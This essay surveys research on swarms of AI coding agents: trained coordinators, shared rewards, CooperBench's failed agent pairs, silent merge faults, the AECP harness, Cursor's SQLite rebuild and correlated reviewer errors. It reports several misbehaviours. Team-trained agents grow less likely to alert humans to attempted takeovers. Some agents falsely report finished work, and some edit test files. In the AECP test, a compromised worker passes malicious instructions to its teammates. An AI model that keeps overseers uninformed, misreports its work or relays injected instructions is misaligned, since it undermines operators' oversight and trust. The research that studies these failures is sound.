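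These results compare a swarm with one agent, rather than a trained coordinator with an untrained one using the same workers. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, which suggests that the coordinator learned something useful. But the results don't show how much of the swarm's final advantage a good prompt could have provided without training.

With Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, Moonshot raised the limits to 300 workers and more than 4,000 tool calls, while the coordinator still took about 15 steps. In one demonstration, the swarm looked for the three leading YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects. Moonshot still reported a 4.5-fold speed-up, so its figures don't show that tripling the number of workers made the swarm faster. The company warns that a swarm task uses several times as much of a customer's credit as an ordinary agent task. It also gives BrowseComp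 scores of 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for the swarm, which are quite different from those in the technical report, and doesn't explain the test conditions.

### Training the whole team

Freezing the workers avoids the credit assignment problem, but it also stops them from learning to help each other. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) instead trains every agent. A team consists of several copies of one small model, with no coordinator or assigned roles. Each agent can message any teammate or all of them, and chooses when to read its own messages.

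All the agents receive the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance scores 0.875, and a team that fails scores 0 however little it uses. Averaging the agents' individual scores would have encouraged each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

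To decide what to reinforce, the training process runs eight separate teams on the same problem. It subtracts the average reward from each team's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Everything the team's members wrote, including useless messages, gets the resulting score as credit. This is crude, but useless messages should appear about as often in low-scoring teams as in high-scoring ones, so the credit they receive tends to cancel out over many problems.

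Jha and colleagues first tested whether agents could pool information. Each of four agents received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team had to return all four in order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but an agent has to collect them all, keep track of who sent each one and wait for the last. Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded on 93% of new problems, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful attempts and 13% for teams whose agents were each rewarded only for their own correct answers.

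The individual rewards failed because sending a number helps only the other agents. More and more agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams learned to have each agent send its number once to everyone. An agent had no reason to withhold its number, since its reward rose whenever a teammate answered correctly.

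A similar problem could arise with self-made tools. A clear description of a script mostly helps the agents who use it later, so a reward for individual results gives the script's maker little reason to write one. Jha and colleagues' agents didn't make tools, but a shared reward might encourage agents that do to write better ones for each other.

The other test was a maze of 391 rooms with one exit, which any agent could in principle find alone. The fair comparison is therefore with agents that train and search separately, where the team succeeds if any of them finds the exit. Six communicating agents beat six separate ones by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

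Communication helped mainly by reducing repeated work. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so agents that couldn't communicate tended to go down the same branch. Disabling messages lowered the success rate of four-agent teams by 19 points. Individual rewards worked as well as the shared one in the maze, because each agent could use its teammates' reports to find the exit itself. Teams that didn't start from examples of good exploration had no significant advantage over separate agents.

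Agents trained in teams of four could also work in larger teams, though every method struggled with 16 agents. On the number task, agents trained with the shared reward and tested in teams of eight solved more than 20 times as many problems as those trained by imitation, but the ratio is so large partly because the imitation teams solved almost none. Larger teams need more reliable communication. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving and being recorded correctly, an agent has an 86% chance of collecting every teammate's message in a team of four but only a 46% chance in a team of 16. Small teams are cheaper to train, but they don't have to learn communication as reliable as larger teams need.

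Jha and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained only once for each condition, so another run might give somewhat different results.

### A version for $50

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) turns the number task into a tutorial that takes about five hours on two powerful graphics processors and costs roughly $50. Four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model learn to pool their numbers. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, the team's success rate on training problems rose from 6.6% to 82.3% after 75 updates to the model, and average tokens per attempt fell by 37.4%.

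The Japanese site oaoage's *TRL* (2026) reports that the trained team solved 26 of 32 problems it hadn't seen, so the improvement wasn't just memorization. Giving an untrained team eight tries at each problem and choosing the best raised its success rate only to 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the trained team needed one try and about 8,000 tokens. Training could therefore pay for itself fairly quickly on a task that an operator repeats thousands of times.

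This is still a toy task, and the main figures come from a single training run. Another run with different software reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates, which is encouraging but not directly comparable. The experiment also didn't compare the team with a single agent given the same token budget. An agent that knows only one number can't solve the problem, and one that knows all four only has to sort them, so the experiment can't show that using a team is a good idea. Hugging Face plans to make that comparison in later posts, using tasks that one agent can complete.

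### Larger models and realistic tasks

Zarov and colleagues used a shared reward on a much larger scale. They trained the coordinator and its workers together, as copies of one 120-billion-parameter model, on 147 kinds of task. A time limit encouraged the coordinator to use its workers, because a team that divided the job well could earn more reward before the deadline.

Their results show that giving every agent the same credit can work outside small puzzles. With up to eight workers, the trained model beat its own single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with a mean gain of 3.6 points. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, its score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%.

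However, a single agent that used as many output tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain. The team's clearer advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Kimi's results show much the same pattern, with most of the speed gain but little of the accuracy gain remaining when the comparison is with a better single agent.

The training also made agents less likely to tell a human when they came across an attempted takeover or cyberattack in tests, though they still refused to take part. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because the training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the team, but they haven't tested that explanation. Training agents on a shared reward may teach them to help each other but not to keep their operator informed.

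### From search to shared code

The biggest open question for a coding swarm is whether coordination learned on search tasks carries over to shared code. Workers editing the same program can break each other's work even when each change is correct by itself, a risk that workers looking up different companies don't face. Jha and colleagues gave each agent its own copy of the maze, so the agents never had to learn to avoid damaging one another's work. Moonshot recommends its swarm for changes that span many files, but its published swarm results cover searching, downloading, reading and writing.

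The closest evidence comes from Zarov and colleagues, whose agents shared files and built software in some of the training tasks. During training, the share of the teams' opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. The share of attempts in which an agent reviewed another agent's work rose from 40% to 67%. Using a team didn't improve results on coding benchmarks, even though these look like sensible habits for a software team.

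This may reflect the benchmarks more than the training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralized teams did no better than one agent on SWE-bench Verified either, and a bug that one agent can easily fix leaves little to coordinate. A better test would use a project large enough to need many agents and compare trained and untrained coordinators with the same workers and total number of tokens. It would score the program only after merging all the changes, so a coordinator would lose credit for dividing the work into pieces that don't fit together.

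## Keeping shared work consistent

The parts of a program can fail to fit together even when every agent has done its own part well, because writing code involves many small decisions that nobody writes down. Suppose an agent adds a function that looks up a customer. If the customer doesn't exist, the function could return an empty value or stop with an error. The brief probably doesn't specify which, so the agent has to choose. Meanwhile, an agent in another copy of the repository may be writing code that relies on the other choice, and neither agent can see the disagreement.

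A single agent makes as many of these decisions, but its earlier choices are in its context window or in files it can open, so its later code is usually consistent with them.

### Cognition's case for a single agent

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used this problem in a well-known argument against using several agents at all. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Yan (2025) described a coordinator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The coordinator asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can go up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the mistaken background and bird.

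Yan argued that giving both workers the user's original request often wouldn't solve this, because the coordinator has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked at some files before splitting the task, and any of those details could change what the task means. Yan's first principle was that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. But two workers running at the same time still can't see each other's unfinished work, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. Yan's second principle was that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

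Yan recommended ruling out, at least by default, any design that broke either principle. The simplest design that follows both is a single agent working in sequence. When a job overflows the agent's context window, a second model can condense the history into the main events and decisions, and Cognition had trained a small model to do this. Yan doubted that agents could settle their differences by talking the way engineers do. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of an interview with Yan, compares communication between agents to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes from one agent to the next.

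This argument was based on experience and a made-up example, not an experiment. The first principle also defeats one of the main reasons for using workers, which is to keep each one's context window small. With ten workers, each would receive everything the other nine have done.

Cognition has since changed its products much more than its argument. By March 2026, one Devin could split a task among other Devins, each with its own shell and tests. The coordinating Devin can correct the others while they work and read the full record of what they did, according to Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins*. The following month, Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that the original observations still held for swarms in which many agents write code in parallel, and that few people used such swarms. The arrangements that worked best had one agent writing while others reviewed its work or gave advice.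 Yan called networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

A Devin that manages other Devins doesn't fit the single-writer rule neatly, since several of them may be writing at once. Yan says the manager keeps the important decisions in one place. Getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrote as if workers could see everything the managers had seen. Workers didn't pass useful discoveries on to the others, probably because their training had never required it, and Yan still listed this problem as unsolved.

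In September, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) said the company had believed since its founding that engineers should delegate to "swarms of agents", but the 2025 post gives a different impression. Two months later the company launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devins for days or weeks. Shao's *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (2026) reports that a Bot can divide up the work of making an Android version of an iPhone app and then keep the two versions in sync. Cognition has an interest in selling many agents instead of one, so its change of direction is only modest evidence that agents now work well together.

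### Two agents adding features to the same program

The best controlled evidence on the problem comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the fall of nearly half that Stanford HAI reported for pairs of coding agents. It has 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each has to add a different feature. The features affect related code but are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing a version that contains them all. In one task, for instance, both agents have to change how a program saves images, for different reasons.

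Each agent could see only its own feature and worked in an isolated copy of the code. It could message its partner at any time, and the message appeared in the partner's next prompt. After both agents had finished, the researchers merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. They used a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, such as indentation differences, so that agents didn't fail because of formatting.

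Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. The difference was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On very easy tasks, the pairs may have had effort to spare for coordination, and on very hard ones, a single agent usually failed too.

In a later version of the study, which Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. This largely answers the objection that the task is unfair because anyone would struggle to work on related code without seeing the other person's copy. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

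The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps talking to each other. This significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly change how many tasks they completed. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Agents could prevent a conflict by agreeing that one would edit lines 10 to 30 and the other lines 40 to 60. In one failed attempt, the agents divided the lines this way but never discussed which values their code should use.

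To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent doesn't take account of what its partner has said it is doing | 42% | One agent announced where it would add a list of filters. Its partner wrote code as if the list wouldn't exist. |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it was done. The merged code had no such check. |
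| Communication: the agents never exchange the information they need | 26% | One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred. It got no answer, and both carried on. |

Fluent messages between agents can hide a failure to account for each other's plans. In an exchange that Stanford HAI reproduces, one agent warned that there would be a merge conflict if its partner also added a particular section heading and data type. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both, and went ahead.

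Broken promises are hard to spot in this setup because neither agent can open the other's files. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the difficulty. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent working in isolation has to rely on what its partner says. The study doesn't test this hypothesis.

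Successful pairs made commitments that were easier to check. They named exact files and line numbers, and both agents confirmed how they would split the work before starting. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of attempts when an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% when it didn't. Agents in trouble tended to ask more questions, so frequent questions may be a useful warning sign for an operator. These are only correlations, and rewording the prompts to encourage better teamwork helped only slightly.

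In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some of this fall was inevitable. Two independent features that each had an 82.8% chance of success would both succeed 68.6% of the time. At that rate, three features would all succeed 57% of the time, and four would 47% of the time. The actual results for three and four agents were well below these figures, so coordination probably got harder as the team grew.

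### A clean merge that produces a wrong price

The most troublesome clashes leave no merge conflict at all. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example from a shop whose program reads prices from a database. Agent A has to make price lookups faster, so it has the program remember each price after the first lookup. Agent B has to add a way of changing many prices at once. In simplified form, they write:

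```
# Agent A
remembered = {}

get_price(item):
    if item is not in remembered:
        remembered[item] = database[item]
    return remembered[item]

update_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    remove item from remembered

# Agent B
update_many(new_prices):
    for each item and price in new_prices:
        database[item] = price
```

Agent A's version of `update_price` deletes the remembered price, so the next lookup fetches the new one. The agent's test looks up a price, changes it with `update_price` and looks it up again, and the test passes.

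Agent B's test looks up a kettle at $100, reduces it to $80 with `update_many` and looks it up again. This passes too, because B's copy of the program doesn't remember prices and every lookup goes to the database. The agents have changed different lines, so Git merges their work without complaint. The merged program then does this:

| Step | Price in the database | Remembered price | Price shown |
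|---|---|---|---|
| Customer looks up the kettle | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Shop runs `update_many` | $80 | $100 | |
| Customer looks again | $80 | $100 | $100 |

The customer sees the old price. After Agent A's change, any code that changes a price must also delete the saved copy, but B had no way to find out about this requirement. A one-line change to `update_many` fixes the problem.

Rerunning B's test on the merged program would catch the fault, but only because the test happens to look up the kettle's price before changing it. If the test looked up the price only after the change, there would be no outdated price saved from an earlier lookup, so the test would pass and the shop would learn of the fault only when customers reported it.

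Xia and colleagues tried to measure how often such faults occur. They took 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a web framework, and had agents make the two changes in each pair separately. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone but failed with both combined. This happened once in 834 runs.

Their first count had been much higher, partly because they had run only A's tests on A's change and only B's on B's change, but both sets on the merged program. If B's change broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure first appeared after merging and looked like a clash. Some agents had also edited the test files. Almost all the apparent clashes disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time.

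They then designed tasks to go wrong. While an agent wrote code that used one of 12 existing Django functions, a script renamed the function, added a required input or changed what it returned. The agent, using GPT-5.5, couldn't see the change, and 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge. Giving the agent a short, accurate message describing the completed change recovered 89 of the 108 runs.

Neither one in 834 nor 105 in 108 is a good estimate of how often changes clash in a real swarm. The Django changes had all been through human review, so developers had probably already made them compatible. The second set of tasks forced a clash almost every time. CooperBench also chose features that overlap, so its 25% has a similar limitation. A better estimate would need records from swarms doing ordinary work, taken before anyone has repaired the result.

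The effect of the message is encouraging, but the message described a finished change, and the researchers generated it from the script that made the change. Agents working in parallel often have only a plan or half-written code to describe. They also have to realize that another agent needs to know, and agent A might not have realized this about its new rule on prices.

### Having the harness enforce agreements

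In most swarms, an agent that receives a message has to remember it, recognize when it matters and act on it. The CooperBench results suggest that agents are unreliable at this. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) give part of the job to the harness. Their agents communicate only through two kinds of structured record, not free-form messages, and the harness stores these records and acts on them.

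Knowledge Artifacts are records of findings. For example, a worker might discover that a function for fetching a user's profile returns nothing when the user doesn't exist, and attach this finding to the function. When another worker opens the function, the harness includes the finding with the code. A worker can also attach a small test that shows the finding is true. If someone later doubts the finding, the harness reruns the test and, if it fails, stops circulating the finding.

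A Contract Artifact describes part of a program that other workers will rely on, including its name, its inputs and what it returns. The harness turns the contract into a placeholder, so other workers can write code that uses the part before it exists. When the part's author submits the real code, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects it if they clearly don't match. If the author changes the contract, the harness notifies every worker that depends on the part, and each must read the new version before it can finish.

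Xue and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole Python project from a written description. They used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every team had three workers and the same division of work. One type of team could send free-form messages. In another, the workers had separate copies of the code and a manager merged their work one piece at a time, with tests at each merge. These are the average shares of hidden tests that the finished projects passed, with the figures for the two rival teams worked out from AECP's reported gains:

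| Arrangement | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% |
| Team with free-form messages | About 41% |
| Team with a merging manager | About 48% |
| Team using AECP | 52.1% |

The team with free-form messages did worse than a single agent, which is consistent with CooperBench and shows that the problem didn't disappear with the 2025 models. With Opus 4.8 on the Doc2Repo benchmark, such a team passed 52% of the tests, while a single agent passed 71%. On one benchmark, the same kind of team used an estimated 26.8% of its tokens repeatedly exploring the code and another 22.2% redoing work that didn't fit together. Better coordination might reduce both problems, which together took up nearly half the tokens.

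AECP was also 16.5% and 24.9% faster than the other two teams. It compared less well with a single agent, using 46% more tokens on average and scoring about the same on Doc2Repo with Opus 4.8 (70% against 71%). In a run with the older Opus 4.6, a single agent did best on easy and medium tasks, and AECP only on hard ones. When the coordinator could choose the team's size, it assigned just one worker to 39 of 104 tasks. This cut the average running time by 18.6% without lowering the score.

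The contract check compares names, inputs and the general form of the output without running the code, so it wouldn't catch the fault in the shop's prices. `update_many` has the right name and inputs but doesn't do everything it should. Agent B could still learn A's rule, but only if A recorded it as a finding in time.

Removing free-form messages also had a security benefit. The researchers gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. In the team with messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and another worker acted on them in eight. With AECP, no instructions reached another worker. However, the compromised worker only tried to send messages, and the researchers didn't test what would happen if it put the instructions in a finding or in the code.

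### Rebuilding SQLite

An operator can follow three workers, but not hundreds. Cursor ran into most of these problems on a much larger scale when it tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. An earlier version of its swarm had struggled with this task. After the browser project, Lin and colleagues redesigned the swarm, and in July 2026 they compared the two versions.

The agents received the 835-page SQLite manual and had to implement all of it in Rust. They had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy of the program or the internet. Cursor scored each new database by the share of queries it answered correctly in a test suite from the SQLite project, which contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents didn't know about this suite. After each run, Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating and for signs that the agents had built only the parts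 the tests covered.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the coding in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, wrote the code. Cursor ran each combination on both the old harness and the new one, with the same time budget.

After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old swarm scored between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every combination, and all four of its databases eventually passed the whole suite, at very different prices. The contrast was clearest with Grok 4.5. The new swarm reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one within two hours because it had gone out of control.

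Cursor wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5. But the newer model was more sensitive to literal or emphatic wording in the instructions, and its runs went into spirals that the other models never produced. Cursor didn't have time to adapt the prompts, so it left the model out. The new harness therefore doesn't work equally well with every model, and an operator who changes models may need to retest the instructions.

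### Five failures and their fixes

Git is too slow for hundreds of agents that save changes constantly, so Cursor also wrote its own version control system. It handled about 1,000 commits a second at its peak, compared with 1,000 an hour for the browser. Every change passes through this system, so conflicts between agents' work appear there first, and Cursor built several of its fixes into it.

Sometimes two coordinators unknowingly designed the same thing. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm split the database into 54 packages, three of which were separate versions of the part that handles SQL, the database query language. Cursor fixed this by changing the prompts. Coordinators must now make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to workers, and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. This is close to Yan's advice to keep decisions in one place, although the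 swarm still has many agents writing at once.

Coordinators that knew about each other could also disagree and repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same files. Merging software can't resolve this because the disagreement is about how the program should work. Agents now record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent reconciles them and the references lead to all the code that has to change.

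Merge conflicts between workers were a more routine problem. A worker that ran into one had to stop, understand what the other agent was trying to do and combine the two changes. Workers were bad at this and usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. In the new swarm, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict.

Many conflicts came from a few enormous files. Each agent added only a little code to a popular file, and no agent was responsible for keeping it short. One file in the old Grok 4.5 run had 7,771 conflicts, and 1,173 agents had worked on it. A worker can now flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to that file while another agent splits it into smaller files.

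The fifth problem was that agents avoided changing the core of the program even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this caution from working on existing software with people watching, where it is usually wise. Cursor now lets an agent break things on purpose by making a small change to the core, even outside its own task, and leaving a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agent responsible for that code finds the comment and updates the code.

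This use of the compiler works only for changes that stop the program from compiling. Agent A's change to the shop's prices wouldn't have stopped it, and neither would most changes to an unwritten rule. Cursor relies partly on several layers of reviewers to find errors that the compiler misses.

### What the numbers show

The difference between the two swarms is much larger in how they worked than in their scores:

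| Measure | Models | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

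Most of the old swarm's commits were probably agents undoing, repeating or repairing each other's work. An operator who measured progress by commits or lines of code would have preferred this swarm, even though it was failing. The number of conflicts is a better warning sign, especially if it rises faster and faster, as it did in the old run.

Conflicts fell to less than a seventieth of the old number, but much of the drop came from agents making fewer changes, so it overstates how much better they became at avoiding each other. The new swarm made about a seventieth as many commits per hour. The old swarm had roughly one conflict for every commit. If the new one kept up its early pace for all four hours, it made around 1,900 commits and had at most about one conflict for every two commits, which is still a real improvement. That pace is about eight commits a minute, far below the 1,000 a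 second that the new system can reach.

The fall in lines of code is more convincing, because the shorter programs did as well or better on the tests. With Fable 5 planning, both versions eventually passed the whole suite, and the new one used less than a sixth as much code. With Opus 4.8 planning, the shorter program reached 100%, while the longer one stopped at 97%. Shorter code might mean that the agents left out features the tests don't cover, although Cursor's review was meant to catch that. The tests compare answers to queries, so a high score isn't evidence that the database is fast or keeps data safe in a crash.

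SQLite is also unusually well documented, and its source code is public. The models had probably seen much of that code in training, even though they couldn't open it during the runs. This would have helped both swarms, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but a company asking for new software can't expect the same results.

Cursor sells coding agents, and according to Shao, SpaceX bought its parent company in August in a deal that valued it at $60 billion. Cursor was therefore reporting on its own product when a lot of money depended on it. The larger problem is that Cursor changed the version control, prompts, conflict handling, reviewing and shared notes all at once. The results are good evidence that the new swarm is better overall than the old one, but they don't show that any single fix was responsible. Testing that would require removing the fixes one at a time and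 repeating the runs, preferably several times each, because swarms given the same task can take very different routes. Some built broad foundations and scored poorly for hours, while others finished one area early and then stalled.

### The Field Guide

Most of Cursor's fixes deal with clashes after they happen, but the Field Guide is meant to stop agents from repeating each other's mistakes. It is a folder of notes that the agents write and organize themselves, and the harness puts the folder's index page into every agent's prompt at the start. The only rule is a line limit, so agents have to remove old notes to make room for new ones.

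The guide gives the agents a shared memory, which the models otherwise lack. A model doesn't learn from its work during a run, so if one agent spends an hour discovering that a test fails unless it runs in a certain folder, the next agent may spend another hour discovering the same thing. Lin thinks the most useful notes are about surprises like this one, since a model can work out the rest for itself. The guide is a form of stigmergy, in which agents coordinate through the changes they make to a shared environment.

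Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements. The evidence on self-written skills is a reason for some caution, although notes about surprises may work better because they contain something the model didn't already know. Because the harness gives the index to every agent, one confidently stated mistake in it could mislead hundreds of them. A correct note may also become false a day later, after another agent changes the code.

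The line limit helps keep the Field Guide short, but it doesn't make the notes correct. With AECP, an agent receives a finding when it opens the code the finding is about, so it doesn't have to read everything in advance. Some findings also come with a test that the harness can run again. The Field Guide is better suited to general lessons that aren't about a particular file. A swarm could use both, and attach a test to a note wherever possible.

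Lin also suggests training models to write notes for their successors and rewarding them when the notes help. Jha and colleagues used a simple version of this idea, a shared reward that taught small agents to pass on their numbers. Notes would be harder to reward fairly, because they may help an agent hours later, while it is working on something else.

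## Checking results and limiting the spread of errors

When a job has many parts, even a low error rate can spoil the result. Suppose a job has 200 parts, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that every part is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

If a reviewer catches 90% of the faults and an agent repairs each of them correctly, the chance that a given part is wrong falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the whole job is right rises to 82%. A second reviewer that catches 90% of the remaining faults raises the chance of a fully correct job to 98%. But if the second reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the first, that chance stays at 82%.

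Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. If they miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that accept the same false claim. For two reviewers that each miss 10% of the faults, it gives these results:

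| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Chance that all 200 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 82% |

The calculation leaves out false alarms. The job has two faulty parts on average, so a reviewer that wrongly objects to 5% of the good parts raises about ten false alarms for every two real faults. Each false alarm takes up an agent's time and may lead it to break something that worked.

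### How much a second opinion adds

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

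independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of questions, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

These results slightly understate the value of panels. An operator usually doesn't know in advance which model is best. The human judges also disagreed on many of the questions, so in some of the shared "errors" the models may have reasonably sided with a large minority. Still, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, far more often than nine independent judges would be.

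In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, using models from different developers did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. In one test, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, this share rose slightly. The tests inferred each model's judgment from its internal activity, so the figures for written reviews may differ.

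The formula shows why the effect is small. For the 200-part job, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the chance of a fully correct result from 92% to 94%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5% raises it to 96%. It therefore makes sense to prioritize low miss rates over differences between reviewers. These goals conflict somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors are more alike.

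### Choosing different reviewers

Reviewers can differ in their model, the information they receive or the method they use. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several arrangements of reviewers using 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

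The gain may have come from GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, being a better reviewer, rather than from the difference between the models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A small outside model was no better than the original model.

Both catch rates are well below the 90% in the opening example. At 42.7%, the chance that all 200 parts are right is 32%, and at 56.7% it is 42%. Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than an agent's own, but an operator shouldn't assume a catch rate without testing it.

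A reviewer can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a program and another review it and return a final version, without running any code. On 116 programming problems, review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. When they reversed the roles, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs but broke 13, which lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 82.8%.

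Claude working alone did slightly better than the successful pair, at about half the cost. If one model is clearly stronger, it may be better to have that model write the code in the first place. A swarm can also require a reviewer to support an objection, perhaps with a failing test, before another agent changes the program.

A model can find some of its own mistakes when reviewing is a separate task. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models looked for security flaws in 89 insecure code samples they had written, and identified 70 as vulnerable. However, the test included no secure code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

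Lin describes how Cursor gave some reviewers the worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code base, and used models with different training and personalities. No single kind of review caught everything, but they worked well together. Lin suspects that this greatly improved the quality of the SQLite runs, and notes that reviewing is much cheaper than the work itself. Cursor hasn't published a measurement of the effect.

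Checking by a different method probably provides the most independence. A compiler rejects an invalid program however convincing the explanation, and a proof checker can play a similar role in mathematics. Tests can find faults that every reader missed, though Bun's misplaced placeholder number got past two reviewers and a very large set of tests.

An operator can also check reviewers for consistency. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an operator can detect this without knowing the right answer. The check can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

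### Building a C compiler

The best example of tests guiding a swarm is a project that Anthropic described in February 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini explains how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted it to be able to compile the kernel, the large program at the core of the Linux operating system.

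The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. They read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

The swarm had no coordinator. Each agent ran in its own container, a type of sandbox, with its own copy of the repository. When a session ended, a simple loop started another with an empty context window. The new agent had to work out the state of the project from earlier agents' notes, then usually took on the most obvious remaining problem.

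To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted its text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini says the agents could handle them.

Each task had its own file, so a claim held up no other agent, unlike the shared lock in Cursor's early group of equal agents. The agents also had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix, so they didn't need a coordinator to divide the work.

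Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini collected existing compiler tests, wrote scripts that built real open-source programs, and added checks after seeing what the agents got wrong. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini required the agents' changes to pass stricter automatic tests.

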